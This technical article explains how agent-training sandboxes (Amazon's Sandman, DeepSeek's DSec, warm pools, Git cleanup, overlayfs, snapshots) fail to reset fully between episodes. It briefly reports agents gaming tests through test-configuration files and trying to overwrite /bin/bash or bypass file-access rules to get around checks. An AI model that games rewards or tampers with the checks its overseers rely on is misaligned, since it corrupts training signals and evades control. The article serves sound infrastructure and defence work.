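# Incomplete environment resets in container-based agent training infrastructure

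## What a reset has to restore and why full resets are costly

An environment reset is incomplete when it fails to return a computing environment to its intended starting state before an AI agent's next attempt at a task. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that writes software needs a working computer for every attempt, with a file system, a shell, compilers and the project's source code. One attempt, from the starting state to the reward, is called an episode or rollout, and the isolated environment it runs in is called a sandbox.

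Training code usually treats the start of an episode as a single operation. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a library of agent environments, gives the trainer three calls in the style of Gymnasium, an older reinforcement-learning toolkit. The reset() call prepares a start, step() carries out an action and state() returns information about the current episode. Resetting a board game means setting out the pieces again, but in a software environment the same call has to reproduce a whole operating-system installation, and operators look for ways to avoid rebuilding it from scratch each time. If their shortcuts leave behind anything that the task's designers did not intend to be there, the next episode starts with that residue.

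*Sandman*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes Amazon's production sandbox service, which created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes the production platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. One DSec unit of about 160 servers handles about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and up to 380,000 at once.

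### One episode from image to reward

A software-engineering task at Amazon consists of an issue to resolve, a code repository at a fixed commit (one recorded version of the code), tests and an image. The image is the read-only set of files from which a sandbox starts. It contains the operating system's programs, the language runtime, the repository and its dependencies.

The trainer requests a sandbox, and Sandman starts one from the image and checks that it responds to commands. In each of the agent's turns, the model generates a command or an edit, the sandbox executes it, and the output becomes part of the model's next input. Files, the working directory and background processes persist between turns because later commands depend on them, as when an agent installs a library in one turn and uses it in the next. The sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model, 74–91% in the traces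 that Yan and colleagues sampled.

When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, a list of line changes relative to the fixed commit. The patch now leaves out test-configuration files because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests. The trainer then starts a second sandbox, the grading sandbox, from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. The test result becomes the reward, and the trainer releases both sandboxes.

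Software that the agent installed, processes it left running and files it changed outside the repository stay in the first sandbox, so they do not affect the tests in the grading sandbox. The AI company Reflection also grades patches in a separate environment, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For tasks done in a terminal, Reflection at first ran the checking program in the agent's own environment, but it stopped because this was a weak defence against reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

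This protection holds only if the grading sandbox starts clean, and it more than doubles the number of clean starts training requires. Amazon counted about 1.9 million sandboxes used for grading in those two weeks and 1.2 million used for the agents' own work.

### Containers, virtual machines and the kernel

The state a reset has to cover depends on the kind of sandbox, and above all on its kernel, the core of an operating system that manages memory, processes, files and network connections. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files, processes and the network. All containers on a machine share that machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated devices removed so that it starts quickly and uses little memory.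 Firecracker and Kata Containers are two common microVM systems.

gVisor, Google's isolation layer, falls between containers and microVMs. It handles many system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel, in a separate user-level process (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift). According to *Tide* (2026), platforms that host agents for many customers now prefer microVMs because a shared kernel doesn't isolate customers from one another well enough.

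Amazon's Sandman uses containers that share the server's kernel, and code from the model runs in them with administrator rights. Its developers considered giving each sandbox a microVM, but that would require either bare-metal servers or nested virtual machines. They say they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. DeepSeek's DSec offers containers, Firecracker microVMs and full virtual machines. It also runs short function calls in containers created in advance. DSec groups its containers inside larger virtual machines, so they share a kernel with one another but not with the physical server.

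A shared kernel is also state that an agent can damage. Huang and colleagues report that one agent ran a recursive text search from the root directory. The search reached a file through which the kernel exposes memory information, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container on that kernel, and deleting the container that caused it does not repair the kernel.

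### The state a reset has to restore

The table lists where an episode can leave something behind. The last column assumes the operator discards the used sandbox and starts a new one from the image.

| State | What can remain there | Does a new sandbox replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Edited source files, Git hooks, compiled artifacts | Yes |
| Installed packages | A different library version, an altered import path | Yes |
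| Home and temporary directories | Tool settings, downloaded files | Yes, unless the operator mounts a shared directory there |
| Environment variables | A changed search path or time zone | Yes |
| Processes | A background server that still holds a port | Yes |
| Memory | Data in running programs, shared-memory segments | Yes |
| Kernel state | Cached file data, kernel settings, damage from a crash | For a microVM, yes; for a container, largely no |
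| Services outside the sandbox | Package caches, databases, logs | No |

Restoring a sandbox from a snapshot, a saved state, brings back whatever the snapshot holds. Cleaning a used sandbox is harder because the operator has to deal with each kind of state separately. Git's commands for discarding changes, git reset and git clean, restore the repository and little else, so Yan and colleagues also record the packages, system and home directories, environment, time zone and processes. They based this list on changes they had seen grading runs make in their own tasks, and it has not been proven complete.

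A single attempt can leave a lot behind. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a benchmark, deliberately starts coding agents from the unfinished work of earlier ones. In its tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the inherited states include installed software, a compiled application and running virtual machines. In its repository tasks, the median inherited state has changes in nine files.

Restoring every bit is not a sensible goal. Two new sandboxes from the same image already differ in their clocks, network addresses and process numbers, and none of this need matter. It is more exact to define a reset by a probability distribution. Let *ρ* be the distribution of starting states that the designers intend for a task, and let *h* stand for everything that earlier episodes did on the same infrastructure. A reset is correct if the next starting state *s* satisfies

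P(*s* | *h*) = *ρ*(*s*) for every history *h*.

Under the equation, the starting state must not depend on what happened before, and it must follow the distribution that the designers intended. Reset fidelity is the degree to which an actual reset meets these two requirements, both in the contents of the sandbox and in the effect on outcomes. A reset can fall short in one of these respects but not the other. For example, a leftover log file changes the contents but probably no test result, while a blocked network connection can turn a pass into a fail without changing any file.

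Yan and colleagues graded the known-correct patches for all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-engineering problems, while varying network access, processor limits, memory, time zone and other settings. The results changed for fifteen patches (3%), eleven because outbound traffic was blocked and four because of processor restrictions. The code and the image were the same each time, so the intended start has to include the execution conditions as well as the files.

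### Earlier episodes, image builds and neighbours

The most familiar failure is residue from an earlier episode. It occurs only when something persists between uses, such as a reused container or a shared cache, and it violates the first demand because the starting state depends on *h*. Starting a new sandbox from the image removes the residue, except for any in the shared kernel or outside the sandbox.

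Residue from building an environment is stored in the image, so every episode starts from the same wrong state, even in a fresh sandbox. The most harmful residue is a copy of the answer. Many training tasks come from real changes in a project's history, and the later commits contain the solution. Reflection removes those commits from its images. It also creates tasks by deleting a working feature and asking the agent to rebuild it. For these tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it scans the images for surviving copies of the deleted code and has adversarial agents try to recover it. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the environments. They use separate accounts from the agents in training, and the platform deletes leftover build data before it packs an image.

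Build residue can also interfere with grading even when no harm was intended. Some of Amazon's task images contain edits to the repository that the fixed commit lacks. A patch extracted against that commit includes those edits, so it can fail to apply in a grading sandbox that already has them. In a 20-step validation run, the grader had to revert the image's own edits before applying the patch in 165 of 640 gradings, all on six of the 23 tasks. Every patch applied after this correction. Without it, Sandman's rules would have given those 165 attempts a reward of zero.

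Sandboxes that run at the same time can share state, which can change an episode even after a complete reset. Earlier versions of Sandman accepted commands over the cluster's network without authentication. In a live check, an unrelated workload ran commands inside other sandboxes. With the same access to a grading sandbox, it could have changed the sandbox's files and its reward. Yan and colleagues did not see this gap exploited, but they did not audit for it either. A more thorough reset between episodes would not have closed the gap. Each sandbox now requires its own access token.

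### What a clean start costs

To create a sandbox, the server must have the image on its disk, start the container or virtual machine, connect it to the network and wait until it responds. Fetching the image often takes longest. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, Yan and colleagues found a median creation time of 17.4 seconds when the server had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. The comparison uses 652 recorded creations, not a randomised test, but the gap also appeared within the same image, server and half-hour. The comparison probably underestimates the gap for the slowest cases, because the analysis had to omit 359 sandboxes whose images took longer to fetch.

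Demand also arrives in bursts. One Amazon campaign averaged 1.8 creation requests per second but peaked at 132 when two runs started together. A single DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and the platform sustains more than 5,000 creations per second.

Whether cached images help depends on how often tasks repeat. Each of Amazon's runs used only 24 to 88 images, and in one campaign about 80% of requests for the same image came less than ten seconds apart. DeepSeek's containers drew on 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific workspaces in one week, and the median image served only three sandboxes within a job. No server could store them all, so Huang and colleagues load image data only when a program reads it. In their samples, programs read 4–13% of an image. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, this method finished the work in about 35 minutes, while pulling complete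 images first took 1.71 times as long.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one extra second per episode adds 278 worker-hours per million episodes. At that rate, Amazon's 13-second penalty for a missing image would come to about 3,700 hours per million sandboxes. The paper also compares single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under the cluster manager Kubernetes and cloud virtual machines. The time until the first command could run differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted sandbox fastest. When the workload included cloning a repository and running tests, the gap between the hosted sandbox and the cloud virtual machine fell to a factor of 1.9. All five authors work at Daytona, which sells sandbox infrastructure, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

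Figures from outside Daytona confirm that preparing containers can take substantial time. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, reports that training iterations averaged 366 seconds, with 15% of that time spent pulling images and launching containers. In iterations with environment timeouts, about one in ten, the average rose to 513 seconds and these steps took 78% of the rollout time. Some preparation is still needed without containers. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a container-free design with much faster preparation, copying the repository and the Python environment still took nearly half of the preparation time.

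How far such delays slow down learning depends on the training design. In synchronous training the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) wait until all sandboxes are ready. *DeltaBox* (2026) expresses the share of time in which they do useful work as

U = (T_gen + T_train) / (T_sandbox + T_gen + T_train),

where the terms are the times for generating the model's actions, for updating the model and for creating the sandboxes. If the GPUs idle throughout a 15% setup phase, U cannot exceed 85%. The developers of *NitroBox*, a sandbox system whose resets are 24.6 times faster than those of the standard container software Docker, cut one training run from 40.6 to 28.4 hours at the same task pass rate.

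Amazon trains asynchronously, updating the model from finished episodes while others continue, so the delays mostly overlap with other work. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learning steps and found that waiting for an agent's sandbox took at most 0.9% of the time, and waiting for fresh grading sandboxes took 4.5–6.8%. They put the cost of the sandboxes' computing resources at 1.7–4.0% of the GPU cost. Sandman therefore creates a new sandbox for each use by default. Reusing grading sandboxes and keeping warm pools of sandboxes started in advance are optional.

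## Warm pools and sandboxes that are cleaned and used again

An operator can shorten the wait for a sandbox by keeping a warm pool of sandboxes that are already running. Whether the pool can pass state between episodes depends on what the operator does with each sandbox after use. In a single-use pool, the operator deletes each sandbox after one episode or one grading, so no earlier episode can have left anything in it. With in-place reuse, the operator cleans the used sandbox and hands it out again, and the next episode inherits whatever the cleaning missed. Product documentation often doesn't make clear which kind it describes, because words such as "warm", "pool" and "release" apply to both.

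### Single-use pools

Agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager from the Kubernetes project, offers a typical single-use pool. The operator writes a template that names an image and the resources it needs, and SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from that template running. A trainer sends a request for one sandbox, called a claim, and receives one that is already running. This avoids the overhead of starting a new sandbox, which is about a second (Kubernetes, 2026), and saves much more time when the server would also have to fetch a multi-gigabyte image.

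Agent Sandbox gives every task its own sandbox by default, according to the project's guide for reinforcement learning. It can also reuse sandboxes in an experimental mode called recycling, where the remedy for a contaminated sandbox is to release it and claim another. Releasing a sandbox evidently means giving it up for good, since otherwise the pool could hand the same contaminated sandbox out again.

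Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial for the company's managed Kubernetes service, is less clear about whether sandboxes are used again. For each answer from the model, its training script claims one of ten waiting gVisor sandboxes in under 200 milliseconds. It runs the answer as a shell script, sets the reward according to whether the script succeeded, and calls a function named delete_sandbox. The function's name suggests that each sandbox is used once, and the training script contains no cleaning step, but a comment in the code describes the call as releasing the sandbox "back to the pool". If the comment were true, the next answer run in that sandbox would start from a repository that the previous answer had edited. Google Cloud's product documentation, *agent sandbox*, adds to the uncertainty by stating that claims allow the system to "reuse existing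 Sandboxes or allocate from a pool". An operator can find out by writing a marker file into a sandbox, releasing the sandbox and looking for the file in later ones.

Amazon's Sandman also has an optional single-use pool. Each waiting sandbox belongs to one image and one repository commit. Before handing over a sandbox, Sandman checks that it responds and that its processor, memory and workspace settings match the request. Sandman then starts a replacement. It also removes waiting sandboxes whose image nobody has requested for a set time.

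A sandbox that has never run an episode can still differ from the intended starting state. Yan and colleagues describe three ways in which this can happen:

- The pool sorts sandboxes by the image name in the request. If that name is a tag, a label that its owner can move to a newer build, the waiting sandboxes may contain the old build. Amazon's training runs therefore named images by digest.
- An early version started sandboxes without the processor and memory settings that the job had asked for. The team caught this before its measured runs. Processor limits alone can change a test result, so the error would have mattered even with every file in place.
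- A sandbox sometimes becomes ready after its requester has given up. Sandman keeps it for the pool only if it carries no agent's label, and deletes it otherwise. The guarantee of single use depends on such records being right.

### Sandboxes that serve more than once

DeepSeek's DSec platform reuses containers for its lightest tasks, which are short and need no lasting state. These include solutions to programming-contest problems, compilation jobs and GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). The platform's FnCall service runs each task in a container created in advance, then performs what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup of task state". It tries to remove what the task left behind but does not guarantee that it will.

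FnCall handles many calls with a small set of resident containers, so one container can run code from many tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend it for tasks that need the least isolation. The tasks are designed to be stateless, but that does not stop a submitted program from writing to a temporary directory or starting a background process. DeepSeek's software-engineering agents instead use DSec's ordinary containers, which the platform creates on request.

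Agent-sandbox's recycling mode keeps one sandbox for successive rollouts on the same image and resets it between them. Sandman reuses only grading sandboxes. It always gives the agent a new sandbox, which training rarely has to wait for. An agent doesn't spend dozens of turns in a grading sandbox, but the tests there run the agent's patched code, so residue in a reused grading sandbox can directly change the reward of a later attempt.

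| System | Sandbox at the start of a use | After the use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-sandbox, default | Unused | Release; the next task claims another |
| Agent-sandbox, recycling | Possibly used by earlier rollouts on the same image | Git restore, then removal of processes and temporary files |
| Google's tutorial | Unused, started in advance | Deletion of the claim |
| Sandman, default | New | Deletion |
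| Sandman, single-use pool | Unused, started in advance | Deletion |
| Sandman, reuse for grading | Possibly used by up to eight earlier gradings | Comparison with a recorded baseline, then restoration or deletion |
| DSec FnCall | Precreated, possibly used | Best-effort cleanup |

### What Git's cleaning commands undo

Git's two commands for discarding changes leave most of a used sandbox untouched and do not fully restore even the repository. `git reset --hard` returns tracked files, those whose versions Git records, to a given commit. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and directories, except those on the project's ignore list.

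Suppose the task involves a Python project with a module written in C. During one attempt, the agent edits the C source file, which Git tracks, and compiles the module into a binary file that the ignore list covers. It adds a post-checkout hook, a script that Git runs after switching to another commit. It also installs a newer version of a library, writes a settings file for Python's package installer in the home directory, and sets PYTHONPATH, a variable that lists extra directories where Python looks for modules. The operator then runs both commands.

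| Change | After git reset and git clean | Possible effect on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Edited source file | Undone | None |
| Compiled module on the ignore list | Remains | Tests run the earlier attempt's code |
| Git hook | Remains | An unexpected script runs at the next checkout |
| Newer library | Remains | Tests pass or fail because of the version |
| Installer settings in the home directory | Remain | Later installations fetch different packages |
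| PYTHONPATH | Remains unless the shell restarts | Python imports a different copy of a module |

Only the edit to the source file is certain to disappear. The compiled module is especially easy to miss because Git reports no changes and the source file is back to its original text. Python still imports the binary, which contains the first attempt's fix, so even an empty patch may pass unless the next grading run recompiles the module.

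With the -x option, git clean also deletes ignored files. This removes the binary, but also ignored files that belong in the image. Many projects need compiled modules or installation records that Git does not track, and without them the tests can't import the project. Every later attempt would then fail, even if it was correct. Amazon's team had a more extreme case, in which a reset wiped the workspace and deleted the task's repository with it. Those sandboxes couldn't be used for further grading, so Sandman had to create new ones until the team changed the reset to preserve the repository.

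The commands also depend on state that the agent can change. Without a named commit, git reset --hard returns to the latest one, which the agent may have made. The agent can also make git clean skip its files by adding ignore rules to an untracked file in the repository's .git directory, or to a file named by Git settings in the home directory.

An operator also cannot fully trust cleaning programs that are inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues report that agents at DeepSeek tried to overwrite /bin/bash, the shell program, to bypass checks or insert commands into later shell sessions. In a reused container, a replaced shell would then run the cleaning script.

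Agent-sandbox's recycling does more than run the two Git commands. It restores the repository to a tagged starting point, cleans up leftover processes and the /tmp directory, and then checks that the repository is at the expected commit and has no changes. If the check fails or the reset stops with an error, the system gives up the sandbox and claims a new one. It also does this when an image's working directory is not a Git repository. The reason given in the guide is that "a polluted sandbox silently biases rewards, worse than a crash".

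Even so, the default would miss several of the changes in the example. It doesn't compare installed packages or inspect Git's hooks and settings, because the developers consider these checks slow and such changes rare, though users can turn both checks on. It also doesn't sweep the home directory. By default, the system sends both the tasks and the reset through one shell session that stays open, so an environment variable set in that shell would remain for the next task unless each task runs in its own subshell. The guide's sample configuration allows 32 reuses, so a missed change can affect a whole series of rollouts.

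### Interpreters that stay in memory

Some residue stays in memory and never reaches the disk. Starting Python and importing a large library can take longer than a short task, so keeping the interpreter running saves time. For GPU tasks in FnCall, DeepSeek keeps a warm pool of Python processes that have already initialised the runtime and imported libraries, so a request can begin its calculation immediately. Huang and colleagues don't state whether each process is single-use or serves several requests, in which case each request can alter the interpreter for the next.

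Python loads a module once per process and returns the same object at every later import. If a task replaces a function in a library, sets a random seed or changes the default number format, the next task in that process gets the altered version when it imports the library. Deleting the first task's files does not undo the change, because it exists only in memory.

GPU tasks are sensitive to smaller leftovers too. DeepSeek uses this service to measure how fast a kernel runs, and a compiled kernel that an earlier request left in a cache can make the result faster. A task that replaced Python's clock function could distort the timing of every task after it.

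A common safeguard is to import the libraries in a parent process, then fork (copy) that process for each request. The copy handles the request and exits, and its changes to memory disappear with it. This works only partly on GPUs, because the copy can't use a GPU connection that its parent has already opened.

Resetting memory is much easier if the designers decide in advance where all the state will be kept. *AgentOmnia* (2026), by the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, trains agents in 5,018 simulated environments, each a Python program with tools that read and change its data. The program declares its state in a fixed set of data structures, and every task specifies their initial contents. The runtime keeps the environments in memory and resets them there. A reset only has to restore the initial contents, provided that no tool stores anything elsewhere in the process. A sandbox that gives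 the agent a full operating system has no fixed set of data structures that holds all its state.

### The precedent in serverless computing

Cloud providers faced the same choice in serverless computing, where customers supply a function and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives. On Amazon's serverless service, AWS Lambda, the first request waits while the platform creates an execution environment and loads the function. Lambda then freezes the environment and may reuse it for a later request to the same function.

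When AWS Lambda reuses an execution environment, objects created outside the function's request handler stay in memory, files in /tmp remain, and unfinished background processes can resume, according to Amazon's documentation. Amazon presents some of this as an advantage, since a function can keep a database connection open or reuse a downloaded file. It also warns developers not to rely on reuse and not to leave one user's data where a later request could access it. The developer, who knows what the function stores, is responsible for keeping data from different requests separate.

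This division of responsibility doesn't work for agent training. The model that writes the code in the sandbox is rewarded for passing tests and isn't rewarded for cleaning up. The operator has to clean the sandbox without knowing what the code did.

*Groundhog* (2023), by Alzayat, Mace, Druschel and Garg, moves this work from the developer to the platform. It takes a snapshot of the function's process after the libraries have loaded but before the first request. While a request runs, the operating system marks the memory pages that change. After the function responds, Groundhog restores those pages and the rest of the process's state, so the next request starts from the snapshot. The method works for any programming language and requires no changes to the function or the kernel.

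Groundhog relies on two properties of serverless platforms: a container handles one request at a time, and a well-behaved function does not need to keep state between requests. Agent training episodes share both properties but can leave more state to reset. An agent may start dozens of processes and change files throughout the system, so restoring the memory of one known process would cover only a small part of the reset.

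### What pools and reuse save

Amazon tested its single-use pool in three pairs of training runs on 16 GPUs each. In each pair, one run created grading sandboxes on request and the other took them from the pool. With the pool, a sandbox was already waiting for 93–96% of gradings, and the median time to obtain one fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds.

In exchange, the runs reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours, averaged over the pairs and counting the agents' own sandboxes, which did not change. Most of the increase came from idle sandboxes, each of which held two processors and eight gigabytes of memory for up to 35 minutes before the pool removed it. When Yan and colleagues replayed the recorded requests with a five-minute limit, idle time fell by about half, and waiting sandboxes still served 94.5–97.7% of gradings.

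It is unclear whether training became faster. The runs with the pool reached their 24th learning step 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs most of that lead came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter. Shorter waits for grading sandboxes cannot explain that difference. Over the remaining steps, the interval between steps was 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. With only three pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about 39 seconds, or 24% of a normal step.

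Three more pairs compared the single-use pool with reuse. Sandman can reuse a grading sandbox up to eight times, and reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% (95% confidence interval 22–36%). The time between learning steps hardly changed.

Reusing sandboxes meant creating fewer of them but used more capacity, because a reused sandbox holds its processors and memory while it waits for another grading of the same task. In replays of recorded requests, reuse took 2–60% more sandbox-hours than the single-use pool, and creating sandboxes on request took the fewest in all eight recordings. Reuse therefore helps mainly when the cluster has trouble creating sandboxes quickly enough, and it does not help an operator who is short of processors.

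Reuse can also multiply the effects of a fault that no episode caused. One of Amazon's sandboxes had a defect in its testing software before its first use. Sandman reused the sandbox three times, and four gradings wrongly gave a score of zero. In a single-use pool, the defect would have affected only one grading.

Pool size also matters. In another experiment, Amazon limited the pool to 32 sandboxes and added new ones at no more than 0.3 per second. About half of all gradings then had to wait for a new sandbox, and their median wait was 38.6 seconds. Obtaining a grading sandbox took 20.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.2 seconds in the runs without a pool.

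Agent-sandbox's developers size each image's pool by its share of the work. If at most *C* tasks run at once, *t* of the *T* tasks use a given image, and *M* is the largest pool allowed, the number of sandboxes to keep ready is

*n* = *C* × *t* / *T*, rounded, but at least 1 and at most the smaller of *t* and *M*.

In their example of 100 tasks on eight images, with *M* set to 32, keeping a sandbox ready for nearly every task takes 92 sandboxes. The formula reduces this to 11 when eight tasks run at once and to 32 when 32 do. Larger pools mainly speed up the slowest requests. In a test with ten problems and eight rollouts of each, one ready sandbox per rollout cut the longest waits from nine seconds to six but left the total running time about the same.

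The developers report much larger gains from recycling. For 50 problems with 40 rollouts each, recycling took 416 seconds and 81 claims, compared with 944 seconds and 1,987 claims when each rollout got a fresh sandbox. The comparison favours recycling because the pool of fresh sandboxes was too small for so many simultaneous requests for the same image, and because the rollouts did no work and so left nothing to clean. The test measures how much recycling reduces the load on the cluster manager, but not how completely it resets sandboxes.

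All these savings depend on repeated use of the same images, since an idle sandbox can't run a task that needs a different image. At DeepSeek, a typical image is used for only a few sandboxes within a job, so most sandboxes kept for reuse would never get another task.

### Phones and desktop computers

Complete resets are less practical on phones. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, describe a training system in which agents operate cloud-hosted Android phones by looking at the screen and tapping on it. Reinstalling a phone's system image takes several minutes, which they consider too long to repeat for every episode. Between episodes, the system only returns the phone to its home screen, so files and clipboard contents can carry over.

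Beechey and colleagues argue that this is more than a compromise. They consider a perfectly clean start unrealistic because some of an agent's actions have effects outside the phone. For example, a post on a social network stays there after the phone is reset. They also expect persistent "noise" and irreversible changes to make agents more robust, since people's phones are full of old files and unfinished tasks. In their mathematical model, what the agent observes may depend on the entire history of its interactions, so the model doesn't require episodes to start from the same distribution of states.

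The paper acknowledges that accumulated changes can make tasks trivial when the set of tasks is limited. If an agent has to set an alarm for seven o'clock and the alarm from an earlier episode is still there, it can succeed by doing nothing. The first experiments therefore include periodic hard resets through the cloud provider's controls.

The comparison with noise is also imperfect because the leftovers come from the agent's own earlier actions and change as the agent learns. A weak agent leaves many abandoned attempts on a phone, while a strong one leaves finished tasks. Practice with either may not prepare an agent for a stranger's phone. The experiments in *Darwin Mobile Agent* examine the stability and speed of training, so the benefit of persistence is still a hypothesis.

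For tasks that need particular conditions, the system has the agent do part of the reset. In a setup phase, the agent creates whatever the task requires, such as a file. It then carries out the task, and in a teardown phase it restores a neutral state, for instance by deleting the file. The agent must complete each phase before starting the next. This gives it practice with longer tasks and avoids a slow external reset.

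But the cleaning then depends on the agent's ability. A new task also begins when the agent runs out of steps, so an agent that gets stuck during the task may never reach the teardown phase. Failed episodes are therefore the least likely to leave the phone clean.

AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark for phone agents, uses ordinary code to reset the phone. Each task comes with its own programs for preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up afterwards, and the benchmark can restore an app's saved data before a task starts. This doesn't depend on the agent's skill, but it covers only the apps and settings the task's designers thought of. OSWorld, a similar benchmark for desktop computers, returns its virtual machine to a saved snapshot between tasks and then opens the files and programs the next task needs. Restoring the snapshot also removes changes nobody foresaw, as long as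 they were made inside the virtual machine.

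## Copy-on-write snapshots and what they leave out

A copy-on-write snapshot lets an operator undo an agent's changes without first finding them, which Git's cleaning commands have to do. The operator saves a clean state that sandboxes can read but not alter, and stores each sandbox's changes separately. Discarding those changes restores the clean state, even if nobody foresaw them. Containers usually do this with overlayfs, a file system built into Linux.

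### How overlayfs stores changes

Overlayfs presents several directory trees as one. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a writable upper layer on top of one or more lower layers, which can be read-only. In a container, the lower layers hold the image and the upper layer starts out empty. Overlayfs then handles each operation as follows:

1. When a program reads a file that exists only in a lower layer, overlayfs supplies it from there and copies nothing.
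2. When a program first opens such a file for writing, overlayfs copies it to the upper layer, together with its owner, permissions and timestamps. The program then works on the copy. A change of permissions also triggers this step.
3. When a program deletes a file that belongs to a lower layer, the file stays where it is. Overlayfs creates a marker with the same name in the upper layer, and this marker (a whiteout) hides the file.
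4. When a program deletes a directory and creates a new one with the same name, overlayfs marks the new directory as opaque. This hides everything in the old one.

Suppose an image contains a small project. The agent edits `calc.py`, deletes `old.csv`, writes `notes.txt`, and replaces the `build` directory with an empty one.

| Path | Lower layer | Upper layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
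| `calc.py` | Original | Edited copy | Edited copy |
| `test_calc.py` | Original | Nothing | Original |
| `old.csv` | Original | Whiteout | No file |
| `notes.txt` | Nothing | New file | New file |
| `build/` | Directory with `cache.bin` | Empty opaque directory | Empty directory |

To reset the files, the operator discards the upper layer and mounts an empty one over the same lower layers. The agent's notes and its version of `calc.py` disappear, and `old.csv` and `cache.bin` become visible again. The lower layers never changed, so it doesn't matter how many files the agent touched or whether Git tracked them. In the earlier Python example, this reset would remove the compiled module, the Git hook, the newer library and the installer settings, all of which survived Git's commands.

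DeepSeek's DSec builds its containers from three kinds of lower layer: a base image, a workspace with the task's repository, and toolkits for the agent. Overlayfs merges these layers and sends writes to an upper layer on the server's local disk. Huang and colleagues also considered mounting the workspaces and toolkits as separate read-only directories, but a mounted directory hides whatever the image has at the same path, and some tools need to write into their own directories, as Python does when it saves compiled files. In a test with prerecorded commands, using the layers instead of unpacking an archive of the same files in every sandbox cut the total time from 79 to 45 minutes.

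A stray write to a shared lower layer would affect every sandbox that uses it. DSec prevents this by storing the layers in EROFS, a read-only file-system format.

### State outside the upper layer

Discarding the upper layer undoes only the changes that went through overlayfs. If an operator mounts a volume in the container, such as a host directory of downloaded packages, anything a program writes there goes directly to the volume and will still be there in the next sandbox with the same mount.

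Shared memory also bypasses the upper layer. Linux programs can exchange data through `/dev/shm`, which looks like a directory but is a separate file system held in memory. Deleting the container normally clears this data, but restoring only the files of a running container leaves it in place. If two containers share this memory, the data remains available to one after the other is deleted.

Running programs keep what they hold in memory after a file reset, such as the PYTHONPATH setting from the earlier example. They can also keep reading a file that the reset removed, because Linux keeps the contents until the last program closes the file. Standard overlayfs fixes its list of layers at mount time, so the operator has to stop the programs that have files open and remount the layers to reset them. In the workloads tested in *DeltaBox*, restarting the agent's worker process took between 0.4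 and 17 seconds.

Network connections have state at both ends. Ending the sandbox's processes closes the local end, but a database keeps any rows the agent has already committed, and a remote service may hold a session open until it times out.

DSec's containers share the kernel of a larger virtual machine, so deleting a container leaves that kernel running, along with its settings and cached file data. Linux may also keep a deleted container's memory control group, the structure that enforces its memory limit, while cached data still counts towards that group. A kernel that has hosted thousands of short-lived containers may therefore have less free memory than a newly started one. There is little public evidence on how far these remnants build up in agent training or whether they change any results.

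An agent can also damage the file system that stores the upper layer. At DeepSeek, one agent tried to get around file-access rules with a low-level command that exchanges the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the internal records of XFS, a Linux file system, and forced it to shut down. Creating an empty upper layer would not repair the file system.

### Disk snapshots and full-machine snapshots

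A disk-only snapshot saves files but no running programs. After a restore, the operating system and any services have to start again, which takes time but gives every program fresh memory. DSec uses incremental disk snapshots, which store only the differences from an earlier state. An agent preparing a task can save a snapshot at any point by calling pack_diff, and later sandboxes start from the saved files.

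A full-machine snapshot also records memory and the state of the virtual processor and devices, so the restored machine continues with the next instruction. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the documentation for its Lambda MicroVMs, such a snapshot contains the memory of all running processes (including background and scheduled jobs), the root file system, network connections, and open files and pipes.

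Snapshots are attractive mainly because they restore quickly. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as four milliseconds. Downloading and initialising a serverless function from scratch often takes up to a minute.

The files and memory in a snapshot have to come from the same moment. Firecracker's snapshot covers memory and devices but not the disk's contents, so the operator has to save the disk separately and keep that copy with the snapshot. Firecracker's documentation also doesn't guarantee that the guest's network connectivity will survive a restore.

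Restoring a snapshot resets a sandbox only if the snapshot predates the episode. DSec also uses full snapshots to pause microVMs when a training job temporarily loses its GPUs. It saves the memory and execution state, shuts the microVM down to free memory, and restores it when the job resumes. The restored microVM keeps everything the agent has done so far, so the paused episode can continue, but a new episode must not start from it.

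### Rolling back files and processes together

Some training methods restore sandboxes much more often than once per episode. In tree-structured reinforcement learning, the trainer starts new attempts from intermediate points in an earlier one, so it must restore the files and running programs as they were at each point.

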